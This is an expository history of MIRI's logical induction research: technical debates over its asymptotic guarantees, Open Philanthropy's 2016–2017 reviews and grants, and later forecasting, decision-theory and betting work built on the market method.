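Kosoy answered that the shortened algorithm keeps more than Rob allowed, because it still resists every trader it includes and many of the useful properties need only a few traders. For example, a single suitable trader is enough to bring the prices on one list of theorems to within 5% of certainty. Rob replied that the published theorems cover infinitely many such properties, that the shortened algorithm keeps only finitely many of them, and that someone would have to work out which ones. Kosoy's answer shows that cutting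 off the list doesn't weaken the algorithm's resistance to the traders that remain, but it doesn't help a user who doesn't know where on the list the relevant trader is.

Rob compared two ways of finding a root of an equation. Newton's method uses the slope of the curve to improve each guess. To find √2 from a starting guess of 1, it gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, and the next guess is correct to eleven decimal places. The other method tests all the fractions in an arbitrary order and keeps the best so far. This also converges, because some fraction lies as close to √2 as you like and the search must reach it eventually. But the list could start with a trillion fractions larger than 100. Rob thought that a proof of convergence alone could not distinguish the two methods, and that LIA's list of traders looked more like the second.

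Kosoy saw two differences. It is trivial that some method converges on a root, but it was not at all obvious that any program could meet the logical induction criterion, so she thought the proof was worth having even if the criterion is too weak. She also found the list of fractions contrived in a way that the list of traders is not, though she granted that this was a matter of taste. Her first point is a good defence of the result as mathematics, but it doesn't address how the algorithm behaves within a human lifetime.

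### How much uniformity one could ask for

Another participant pointed out that a uniform guarantee against all traders would be far too much to demand, because a trader can have facts hard-coded into it that would take others a very long time to compute.

Three consecutive digits far out in π have a thousand possible values. A reasoner with no way to tell these values apart should charge a tenth of a cent for a share that pays $1 if a given value is correct. A trader that happens to have the correct value written into it then multiplies its money by a thousand, and with longer runs of digits the multiple can be arbitrarily large. Only a reasoner that already knew every answer could prevent such wins, so they are not evidence that the prices were unreasonable.

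The same participant thought that resisting one trader at a time was already very valuable, because a single efficient trader can police a growing set of sentences, search for proofs in several ways and enforce many statistical patterns at once. Rob argued instead that critics could question the idea of efficient traders as well as the theorems, because the MIRI team had introduced that idea itself. He suspected that it was the wrong way to frame the problem if it yielded too weak a guarantee and the obvious stronger guarantee was impossible.

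### Why no program can supply the date

Alex asked for something weaker than uniformity. The time needed could differ from sentence to sentence, as long as a program could compute, for any sentence, how long to run the market before the sentence's price was close to its limit. He showed that no such program exists.

If an algorithm could take any sentence φ and return a day after which the price of φ stays within 0.25 of its limit, we could run the market until that day, then accept φ if its price was above 0.5 and reject it otherwise. If φ is provable, its limiting price is 1, so the price that day would be at least 0.75 and we would accept it. If φ is refutable, its limiting price is 0, so the price that day would be at most 0.25 and we would reject it. Other sentences could go either way. This procedure would always finish, so it would define a computable set that contains every provable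 sentence and no refutable one.

Logicians have long known that no such set exists for a consistent theory that can describe computations. Suppose a procedure could decide membership in such a set, accepting every provable sentence and rejecting every refutable one. Gödel's method of self-reference lets one write a sentence G that amounts to "the procedure rejects G". The procedure finishes on G, and the theory can prove the result of any finished computation. If the procedure accepts G, the theory proves that it does, which refutes G, so the procedure has accepted a refutable sentence. If it rejects G, the theory proves that too, which proves G, so the procedure has rejected a provable sentence.

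Non-dogmatism already ruled out a computable bound on how long a logical inductor's probabilities for provable sentences take to converge. Alex's argument doesn't use non-dogmatism or anything else about markets, so it applies to every computable method whose probabilities go to 1 for theorems and to 0 for refutable sentences, including Demski's 2012 scheme. It would therefore be unfair to rate logical induction below a rival for lacking such a bound, since no computable method with those limits can have one.

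Alex concluded that an asymptotic result is encouraging when methods that have it also tend to do well in the cases people care about. Polynomial running time is often encouraging in this way, because someone may find a faster version of a slow algorithm. He compared logical induction to a randomised program whose yes-or-no answers are right only slightly more than half the time, by a margin of, say, one part in 2^100. Each run may be quick, but a reliable majority vote would take something like 10^60 runs. Similarly, an efficient approximation to logical induction might finish each day's computation quickly but need more days than anyone could run.

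Alex anticipated the objection that the main attraction of logical inductors is that they learn patterns well before the proofs arrive, rather than how they behave in the limit. He replied that the theorems about this early learning also hold only "eventually", in the same sense. A list that repeats one theorem φ every day supports his point, because the guarantee for that list is the same as the guarantee that the price of φ approaches 1. A program that could compute when the guarantee takes hold for every list could therefore do so for every theorem.

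### Learning theory and the role of the prior

Kosoy's first defence was that half of theoretical computer science is asymptotic. She gave an example from statistical learning theory, where a standard method is to choose, from some class of rules, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. This works whenever the class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are. Many classes of neural networks meet this condition, but finding the best network for a set of examples is computationally intractable in general. Engineers instead use gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps and works well, although nobody had fully explained why. Kosoy expected logical induction to have similarly efficient variants that work on some large natural class of problems.

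The example shows that an impractical ideal can coexist with a practical method. It is less helpful on the point in dispute, because the VC dimension theorem is uniform. For a class of dimension d and a margin ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d/ε², whichever rule in the class is best. Rob was asking for this kind of information about rates, which the logical induction criterion doesn't provide.

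Kosoy's comparison with Bayesian reasoning is closer. How fast a Bayesian learns depends on the prior, the probability each hypothesis starts with. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 1/1,024 and correctly predicts every toss of a coin, while its only rival gives each toss 50%. Every toss doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, so the two are about equally likely after ten tosses. If the first hypothesis started at one in a million, it would take about twenty. And if two hypotheses agree about the first million observations, nobody, human or otherwise, can tell them apart any sooner. Kosoy concluded that convergence cannot and should not be uniform.

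That is reason enough to reject the demand for a single date. But in the coin example, a Bayesian who knows the prior can calculate the delay. The logical induction criterion contains no prior, so calculating anything similar requires looking at how a particular logical inductor is built.

### A limit on mistakes

Kosoy did so for her own forecasting method, and found a limit on how much any one trader can win. Another participant noted that LIA has the same property, although the MIRI team had not spelled it out. It follows from two of LIA's limits: the firm gains at most $1 in total, and the copies of traders inside it together lose at most $2. So the contribution of any one copy to the firm is at most $3. If trader k, on a budget of b dollars, wins G dollars, the firm receives G/2^(k+b), and therefore

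G ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b)

Trader 5, on a budget of $3, can win at most $768. Trader 100, on the same budget, can win at most about 3 × 10^31 dollars. Even a limit that large can be useful, because a trader that reinvests its winnings and doubles its money each time it exploits a market error would reach it after about 105 wins. The limit works much like the prior in the coin example, where a less probable hypothesis needs a few more tosses.

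This guarantee is finite, so it answers Rob's charge that nothing can be said about an individual trader before infinity. It is compatible with Alex's proof, though the two seem to conflict, because it limits the number of wins and not the number of days. A trader that buys underpriced theorems has to wait for each proof before it can collect and bet again. The wait may be longer than any program can predict, and in the meantime the market may keep underpricing other theorems without losing money.

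Kosoy said that she cared much more about forecasting than about formal logic, and her defence works better for forecasting. A forecaster of daily observations sees each result on schedule, so a cap on mistakes is close to a cap on days with bad forecasts. Rob, however, thought the criterion's weakness mattered even more in forecasting. A market that meets the criterion without LIA's accounting need not have any such cap. Unproved conjectures pose a further difficulty, because there is no schedule for resolving them.

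### The order of the traders

The limit also shows how much depends on a trader's place in the list, which LIA leaves arbitrary. Kosoy proposed putting simple traders first, for instance by giving each a weight of 1/2^L, where L is the length of its program in bits. This applies Occam's razor, as Solomonoff's theory does. She thought this answered Rob's complaint that LIA resembles an author who writes by generating every possible string of characters in an arbitrary order.

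Rob said he would be interested to see the results, but he questioned how much credit the criterion would deserve for them. He compared it with structural risk minimisation, a method from learning theory for choosing how complex a rule to fit. Someone fitting a curve might try straight lines first, then parabolas, then higher-degree curves, and stop when the extra flexibility does more harm than good. Any order would work in the long run, since the search eventually reaches every class of curves, but in practice the method succeeds because it reaches a good class early, and the theory contains a term for flexibility that justifies the order. Kosoy replied that the theory permits arbitrary orders too, and that low-degree curves do well because most functions people meet are fairly smooth. In her view, the order reflects an expectation about the world in both learning theory and logical induction.

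She seems right about that, but nobody in the exchange had a theorem showing that a simplicity ordering gives logical inductors good early prices. In Solomonoff's theory, the choice of programming language makes only a limited difference to the predictions. Kosoy did not know whether the same is true of logical induction, where the time limits on traders complicate any translation between languages.

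By the end, the two agreed on more than their opening positions suggested. Kosoy granted that resisting each trader in the limit is too weak a property by itself, but defended it as a necessary first step towards stronger ones. Rob allowed that merging many traders into one might lead to good practical algorithms, but said he would have been just as hopeful about that without the theorems. He thought the criterion might serve at best as a sanity check, and perhaps not the right one, since a fast algorithm could need to make some of the errors that the criterion forbids.

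If logical induction solved logical uncertainty, it did so as an existence proof. The MIRI team showed that a computable reasoner can have coherent limits and can eventually learn any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. But if someone runs LIA for a million days and gets a price of 0.62 for a conjecture, those theorems don't guarantee that 0.62 is a sensible probability.

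## How reviewers and a major funder judged the work, 2016–2017

Outside experts assessed this line of research shortly before *Logical Induction* came out. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that counted risks from advanced AI among its priorities, considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, when MIRI's whole budget was about $2 million a year. Few people were clearly qualified to judge such unusual work, so Open Philanthropy arranged detailed reviews of five recent results that MIRI thought noteworthy.

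Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an unfinished draft by Kosoy, and the still unpublished result on logical induction. The fifth was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had developed a way for a theorem prover to reason about proofs in its own logic.

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

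Logical induction got much less scrutiny. MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation and reviewed it. The 2016 verdict therefore depended mostly on the work that led up to logical induction.

### What the reviewers made of the two precursors

In Open Philanthropy's summary, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, and they disagreed about Kosoy's draft. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The comparison is a little harsh, since the five results were only a selection and Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour newer staff.

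Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the comments on both precursors. One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* couldn't see why its conditions were the right ones. Someone who has to act soon must use the algorithm's early estimates, and the reviewer suspected that no program could compute how close these were to their limits. Alex's argument in the debate over limits shows that the suspicion was correct.

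Another reviewer accepted the aim of giving each possible value of a far digit of π a probability of about 10%, but wanted natural examples in which this algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't. Soares agreed that the paper lacked them and offered one. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of induction, each allowing proof by induction for one property of numbers. Demski's 2012 scheme treats these axioms independently, so the chance that it accepts all of them is zero. If each had a 90% chance, the scheme would accept all of the first hundred about once in 38,000 tries. In the newer algorithm, one short random program can list all the axioms, so the whole set has a positive probability.

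*Asymptotic Convergence* fared worse. One reviewer found gaps in its main proof, and Jessica Taylor later wrote a note that filled them. The same reviewer thought it close to "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the problem exists only because computing power is limited. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. An adviser objected that the paper leaves out the hard part of logical uncertainty by assuming, more or less, that whoever predicts short computations well also predicts long ones well.

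Soares agreed with much of this. Before the reviews, he had estimated a 20% chance that outside reviewers would rate *Inductive Coherence* "good", and an 8% chance for *Asymptotic Convergence*. He thought the papers mattered mainly because their methods conflicted. In October 2016 he added that MIRI had finished the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* in less than a week, and that the impressive step was Garrabrant recognizing the two requirements and seeing that they conflicted.

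That defence is easier to accept after reading *Logical Induction*, which resolved the conflict. But the outside reviewers had only the separate papers, so it is not surprising that they judged each on its own.

### Whether limits and ideals matter for real systems

The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had a more basic objection, that safety depends on whether a fixed system behaves reasonably with the computing power it actually has. A system that misses some patterns could still be safe if it is well calibrated. But an inductively coherent system could be certain today of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time.

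The adviser preferred work like the repair of Q-learning, a popular method for training programs by reward. Researchers had found a specific kind of overconfidence in a real system, removed it and improved the system's performance. A Q-learning program estimates how good each possible move is and uses the highest estimate as the value of its position, which makes it too optimistic. Suppose two moves are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate is too high three times in four, so the higher of the two averages 0.5. A later method, double Q-learning, chooses the move with one set of estimates and values it with another. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the average in this example returns to 0.

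Soares agreed that such research was worth doing. He expected the machine-learning community to do it anyway, so MIRI could add more by working on problems that others neglected. He thought the real disagreement was about whether dedicated research could change how people build AI as much as the move from hand-written expert systems to deep learning did, and whether such a change was necessary. This is a reasonable answer about how to divide the work, but it does not resolve the technical objection, because he did not argue that a guarantee about the limit can be used to predict how a fixed system will behave.

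An adviser who reviewed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper raised a different objection. The adviser expected AI agents to be "heuristic reasoners", which use logic when it helps but don't work mainly by proving theorems, and doubted that problems in the foundations of logic would matter for such agents.

Soares replied that if heuristics approximate something that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either. He noted that the paradoxes of self-reference also arise in systems that aren't built on logic. If someone asks a neural network, "Will you answer no to this question?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong, however the network arrives at its answer. A designer who wants a system to reason sensibly about itself should therefore know which kinds of self-reference are reliable. Logical induction provides some of this knowledge through its treatment of liar sentences.

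The reply is convincing about self-reference but less so about logical uncertainty in general. People make sensible guesses about conjectures without knowing of any ideal that their guesses approximate. Another adviser thought developers would probably have to build systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question". If so, developers would judge a system's confidence by testing it, and might never need a theory of where that confidence should come from.

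### The first grant and the public reception

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work the funder might support. It called the second judgement especially tentative. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

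Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations". Its staff thought they might be wrong about research that few people could assess. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The staff also hoped to bring more researchers into the field, and they credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. Part of the money was a reward for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

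MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September. Six days later, in *New paper* (2016), it released *Logical Induction*.

Yuan soon wrote on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, that the paper excited him and that he hoped more mathematicians would take notice. He speculated that it might shed light on informal arguments from probability, such as one by Kent Boklan and John Conway about Fermat primes. Fermat primes have the form 2^(2^n) + 1, and the only known ones are those for n = 0 to 4. A crude version of such an argument assigns each larger number N of this form a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime. These probabilities add up to about 0.09, so further Fermat primes look unlikely, but this is not a proof.

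David Corfield was more doubtful. He picked up the paper's admission that nobody can direct the algorithm to a chosen conjecture, and he thought that a mathematician's reasons for believing a conjecture were among the most interesting parts of the subject. Many of those reasons are analogies. One of Corfield's examples was Leonhard Euler's treatment of sin(x)/x, which Euler factored as though it were an ordinary polynomial:

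sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

The coefficient of x² is −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π² on the right and, from the usual series for the sine, −1/6 on the left. Euler concluded that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. He was right, although the theorem that justifies the factoring came much later. Corfield wanted to know what about the resemblance to polynomials made Euler trust it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's five authors, replied that logical inductors do learn from analogies in one sense. If an efficient program can pair claims about one kind of object with matching claims about another, and the claims in each pair are usually both true or both false, the inductor will come to assign them similar prices, except where it has a better way to predict the differences. He also argued that if mathematicians make creative leaps by some repeatable procedure, an efficient trader could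 presumably use it too, and the inductor's prices would eventually have to be at least as accurate.

Another mathematician in the discussion doubted that many real analogies come as matched lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. Euler was considering one function, whereas the theorem is about infinite lists and holds only in the limit. Benson-Tilsen's reply shows that logical induction doesn't exclude reasoning by analogy, but it doesn't explain why anyone should trust a particular analogy.

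In its October newsletter, MIRI (2016) also pointed readers to a discussion of the paper on Shtetl-Optimized, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. That month, a sceptic named Gregory remarked on an online forum that the bloggers were all former MIRI staff or people already within its sphere of influence. Soares confirmed that Yuan had been an unpaid intern at MIRI in 2013 and had occasionally tutored its staff, but said he didn't think MIRI had ever worked with Aaronson, though they were on good terms. Gregory's remark was therefore fair about Yuan, whose enthusiasm is weak evidence of outside support. The other mathematicians who commented on Yuan's post mostly asked questions or recommended different approaches. Terence Tao pointed to Boaz Barak's proposal for a Bayesian form of complexity theory, but noted that it did not yet have much of a rigorous framework.

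Gregory had a more serious complaint about how MIRI explained its poor reviews. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had put in 100 hours. If even they had not understood the research, Gregory thought, MIRI looked more like "a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares blamed himself for explaining the work badly, and said he had not expected Open Philanthropy to give the reviews of the two precursors so much weight. Gregory bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable.

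### One enthusiastic review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, enough to cover about half its annual budget. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI described the grant as by far the largest contribution it had received. Gregory conceded the bet, and Shulman had him send the $1,000 to MIRI.

The change resulted largely from one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field and was highly regarded by at least one of its close advisers. It had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement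 of MIRI's approach.

This researcher did not necessarily disagree with the 2016 reviewers, because nearly all of them had judged only the precursors. This review is therefore the best evidence from this period that a strong outside researcher valued logical induction itself. But it is one opinion, and Open Philanthropy did not explain what the reviewer admired. The reviewer might have valued the result as mathematics or for what it could do for AI safety, and the two reasons would support quite different conclusions.

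Open Philanthropy remained sceptical. On balance, its advisers' opinions still counted against the research, and it said it would not normally make such a large grant because of one review. But it now found a stronger case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably support research it expects to fail if there is a small chance of a large benefit. When Open Philanthropy later made a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, its view of the main arguments for and against had changed little.

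### Dewey's argument that learning would leave little to add

In a 2017 essay, Dewey gave his own view of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. Logical uncertainty was one of the main topics of this research. Dewey agreed with MIRI that the existing ideal theories were unsatisfactory, and that people should worry about advanced AI if nobody could describe what it was doing in a way that justified confidence. But he doubted that the research would produce such a description.

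One reason was that Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a working AI system. Solomonoff's theory, a close precedent, did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Someone might in principle describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff's method, but the description might be useless for understanding how the network could fail. Dewey also noted that few AI researchers strongly advocated the research, even among the thoughtful ones he would have expected to like it. He accepted that MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities explained some of this, but not all.

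Because of these doubts, he gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build AI systems with the right goals, assuming it reached maturity and people did relatively little other work on the problem. He lowered this to about 10% after taking other research into account.

Dewey thought the most promising alternative was to train systems to reason as people do. Developers would train a system on examples of human reasoning, or on people's approval of its reasoning, instead of rewarding it only for results. Drawing heavily on Christiano's writing, Dewey argued that such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. The system would also learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use when they are unsure which theory of reasoning is correct. Developers could train it to notice unfamiliar situations and consult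 people before acting. If all this worked, Dewey saw little room for a formal theory to help.

This was the first form of the claim that learning makes a theory of logical uncertainty unnecessary. A system of the kind Dewey described would give the far digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7 because sensible people do, and nobody would have to derive the figure from a criterion. The claim was then a forecast, and Dewey admitted that his arguments were loose and that researchers had done little work on the approach. He was about 75% confident that it or other research was more promising than MIRI's.

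Dewey allowed that some parts of MIRI's programme might turn out to be necessary for reliability, and gave logical uncertainty as one of two examples. He thought this unlikely, but it seemed to him the main way that learning from people might come to depend on MIRI's theory. A system that imitates people learns how they handle the questions they can judge. That might not be enough if the system has to weigh the results of computations far beyond anything people have checked.

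Soares answered with MIRI's long-standing argument that any system reasoning realistically about the world must deal with logical uncertainty. MIRI did not have a specific accident in mind, but it expected that an understanding of how a system reasons would be hard to improvise late in development. Soares hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way as ordinary probability theory. Engineers don't build every program by applying Bayes' theorem exactly, but the theorem helps them see why some methods work.

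Soares was surely right that capable systems would face logical uncertainty, but their designers may not need a theory of it, because training might produce good judgement that nobody can explain. His comparison with probability theory is a reason to hope for such a theory. However, engineers had used probability theory successfully for decades, and logical induction had no such record.

In the discussion under the essay, Christiano pointed out that logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. A trader can earn a large share of the market's money by doing well in familiar conditions, then trade badly when conditions change, just as a trained network can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Christiano thought this was a reason to work on these shared difficulties first, before problems such as logical uncertainty. If he was right, even a practical logical inductor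 would not by itself have provided the reliability that Dewey's exception was about.

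## What was built on logical induction, and what was not, 2017–2026

Most researchers who built on logical induction after 2016 used its market method without the logic, to forecast observations, make decisions and bet on claims that no proof or calculation will settle. Researchers made much less progress on the original task of giving a particular unproved claim a sensible probability in a reasonable time.

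Garrabrant and colleagues presented a shortened version of their paper, without the proofs, at a 2017 conference on rationality and knowledge. They kept the full text as a preprint and last revised it in December 2020. Much of the later discussion took place on the forum LessWrong. Its index page for *Logical Induction*, a rough guide to the activity, lists 18 posts from 2017 to 2020 and 16 from 2021 to early 2026. Readers gave eight of those 16 a score of one point or less, and two others are introductions. Garrabrant's last post on the list dates from July 2020, while Demski added two in November 2025 on what he calls market logic.

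### What the authors thought was missing

In their 2019 survey *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant and Demski still listed logical uncertainty among the open problems in understanding agents that are part of the world they reason about. They called logical induction "an early attempt" to do for mathematics what Solomonoff's theory does for prediction.

Garrabrant and Demski explained the difficulty by comparing probability to a scale and logic to a tree. A Bayesian puts weights on the scale, one for each way the world might be, and removes those that the evidence rules out. This requires knowing what each hypothesis predicts, but the consequences of a hypothesis branch without end. No program can compute probabilities that agree with all the consequences of arithmetic, so a program's prior doesn't contain a single fully correct hypothesis. If the program simply updates on each new proof, its probabilities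 can swing back and forth forever. Logical induction avoids the swings, but they wanted a general account of how an agent smaller than its world should reason.

Andrew Critch, another of the five researchers behind the result, wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) with David Krueger. They described two gaps in the theory, which sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. They thought a better theory could have practical value by predicting the outcomes of machine-learning experiments, so that nobody would need to run them.

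### Forecasting without logic

Logical induction assigns probabilities to logical sentences, but Kosoy wrote in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (2017) that its principles apply much more widely. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applied them to a forecaster that receives an endless series of observations.

Bayesian forecasters usually have performance guarantees only if one of their hypotheses describes the whole series of observations. Kosoy considered this condition unrealistic, because a forecaster always needs more computation than any hypothesis it considers, so the world would have to be simpler than the forecaster. If every second bit in a series repeats the one before it, she wanted the forecaster to learn the repetition even if it never finds a pattern in the other bits.

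She called such a partial description an incomplete model. Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The model for the repeating bits contains every distribution in which the repetition is certain. Another of her examples is a sensor with three possible readings, each always with a probability of at least 10%. That model fits any process, provided the sensor replaces the true reading with a random one 30% of the time.

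Kosoy kept the market from logical induction, with a forecaster that announces probabilities for all possible futures and gamblers who bet at those odds. As in LIA, a fixed-point theorem guarantees a forecast at which the gamblers together make no net profit, so the forecasts must approach any rule whose violations a gambler could keep exploiting. Kosoy proved that for any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, some forecaster converges with probability 1 to every model on the list that the world satisfies.

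Her forecasts obey the laws of probability at every step, whereas a logical inductor's prices do so only in the limit. She could require this because the observations have no hidden logical consequences for the forecaster to miss. But she left computing time out of her analysis, so her theorem doesn't provide a forecaster that anyone could run.

MIRI announced the paper in June 2018 and said it showed that the methods were useful for "classical sequence prediction unrelated to logic." Kosoy thought the name "logical induction" had become misleading. She considered "mercantile forecasting" and "Dutch forecasting" as alternatives in *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*.

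In 2019 Kosoy and Demski discussed whether the logic in logical induction mattered. Kosoy said logical induction had helped move her away from strict Bayesianism, but she didn't think logic was the important part. She could explain how good predictions help an agent get what it wants, but not how logic does. Demski answered that an agent can test ways of reasoning on programs it can run, then use the successful ones on programs that would take too long to run. For example, an agent that has just worked out the rules of chess could learn a lot by thinking through possible games. Kosoy agreed that the idea had merit but saw no need to study it with formal logic.

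Demski valued the result because it had improved his understanding of how mathematicians make conjectures. He gave logical induction as an example of how attempts to model things people do easily, such as judging how likely a sentence of arithmetic is to be true, tend to produce methods that nobody can run. He thought that researchers now had some idea of "what it means to do well at the task", but that people clearly don't do it that way, so "there is still something left to understand". This seems the fairest short assessment of the result.

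### Whether the criterion picks out the right reasoners

A forum contributor writing as Diffractor showed that a reasoner that starts with a logical inductor's limiting prices and never changes them fails the test. This is surprising because those limiting prices are coherent.

The following trader shows how this can happen, if we ignore the rule that trades must be continuous. It starts with a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The prices of the sentence and its negation add up to $1, so the trader can buy a share in one of them for at most 50 cents. It then picks a second sentence that would still be undecided if the first purchase were added as an axiom. It combines the first purchase with either the second sentence or that sentence's negation, and buys a share in whichever combination is cheaper, for at most 25 cents. The third share costs at most 12.5 cents, and so on.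 The trader never spends more than a dollar in total, but some world consistent with the theorems always makes all its purchases true, so its possible gains have no limit. An ordinary logical inductor can raise its prices as the trader buys, which is impossible if the prices are fixed.

Demski found this puzzling but not very damaging, and he described a weaker criterion that would allow fixed prices. He also objected that the logical induction criterion tests a market against a single deductive process. Someone who knew which theorems that process would prove could write a program that had the answers built in and passed without learning anything. Demski thought the 2016 paper should have required an algorithm to satisfy the criterion for any deductive process it was given. LIA already meets this requirement, since *Logical Induction* constructs it for an arbitrary deductive process.

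Demski also stated from memory a theorem, proved mostly by Sam Eisenstat, that the weak and original criteria agree once both are made universal. If it holds, the choice between them hardly matters. But Demski said the theorem might need further technical assumptions, and when asked later, he said he had not written it up.

### Learning to decide

A logical inductor produces probabilities but does not specify how to use them to make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, adapted the approach to an agent that faces a sequence of decisions. In each round the agent chooses an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but never learns what reward the other options would have given.

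Hypotheses take the place of traders. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward in each round. The agent also estimates its own reward, and Oesterheld and colleagues required that these estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. They also required the agent to keep testing the recommendations of any hypothesis whose promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates. The agent may go on rejecting such a hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promised ones.

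Their main example uses binary digits of π. In each round the agent chooses between a fixed sum, which varies by round, and a bet that pays $1 if some distant digit is a 1. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises exactly that amount. Because this promise always holds, the agent's estimate must eventually be at least the fixed sum. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet pays 50 cents on average, so this hypothesis does better than it promised and the agent can't keep rejecting it. Other hypotheses promise 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on, which pushes the estimate up to at least 50 cents.

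The agent must therefore expect at least 50 cents or the fixed sum, whichever is larger, and because it is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the bet when the fixed sum is below 50 cents and take the fixed sum when it is above 50 cents, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. So it acts as though each digit had a 50% chance of being a 1, although the theory doesn't require it to assign probabilities.

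The criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues also handles a decision version of the liar paradox. An agent can take either 50 cents or a box that contains a dollar only if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would know its choice in advance, and would then want the other option. An agent that meets the criterion learns to take the 50 cents.

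Oesterheld and colleagues wrote that a theory that tells us at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture "cannot exist". The conjecture is either true or false, so one of two very short programs is already perfect: the one that bets everything on it or the one that bets everything against it. Their criterion applies only to an endless series of decisions, and even then the agent need not start out betting sensibly on the digits of π. This makes the theory a poor substitute for a mathematician's judgement about a single conjecture.

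### Claims that no proof will settle

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) returned to the logic in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. They called logical induction the "crown jewel" of the work on logical uncertainty, but found three limits in it. It makes no use of the relation between a general claim and its instances, such as "some number has property P" and "7 has property P". It depends on a particular formal theory and cannot justify trusting that theory. It also doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic.

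They were interested in claims such as "there are infinitely many twin primes" (pairs of primes that differ by 2). No finite search can confirm this claim, because the last pair found might be the last there is, or refute it, because the next pair might lie beyond the range searched. A proof may settle it one day, but if a market settles bets only when a proof appears, traders are betting on whether the claim is provable, not whether it is true.

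Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh showed that paying traders according to what is true of the numbers checked so far can reward bets on false claims. Their example is the claim "some number is at least as large as every number." It is false, but it looks true when only the numbers up to 100 are checked, because 100 is at least as large as all of them. The same happens at any other stopping point. They also proved that for sufficiently complicated claims, no computable payment rule can converge to the right answer in every case.

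They replaced the payment with a game that the logician Jaakko Hintikka had used to explain the meaning of "every" and "some". For twin primes, an opponent names a number and the owner of a share must name a twin-prime pair above it. A calculation then shows who has won. In general, the owner picks numbers to try when the claim is that some number has a property, and the opponent picks when the claim is that every number has it. Each pick removes a "some" or an "every" from the claim, until what remains can be checked by calculation.

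This gives every claim of arithmetic a date on which bets can pay out, without a theorem prover. But the price of a claim then measures how well traders can defend it, not how likely it is to be true. Suppose a number with some property exists but is far too large for anyone to find. The claim that it exists is true, but a share in it is worth very little because its owner can't produce the number. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accepted this and compared it to constructivism, the view that to prove something exists one must show how to find it. They described the formal version as "very theoretical", although they thought an ordinary trading system could run the game.

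### Speed and dates

None of these successors produced a fast version of logical induction or used one to estimate the probability of a real conjecture. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) suggested using markets of small programs to train language models to reason. They cited logical induction as a sign that markets are good models of reasoners with limited computing power. But they only made proposals, and the programs in their markets would trade goods or the right to act instead of shares in mathematical claims. The next formal attempt to estimate particular quantities, the heuristic estimator, started from arguments about those quantities rather than bets.

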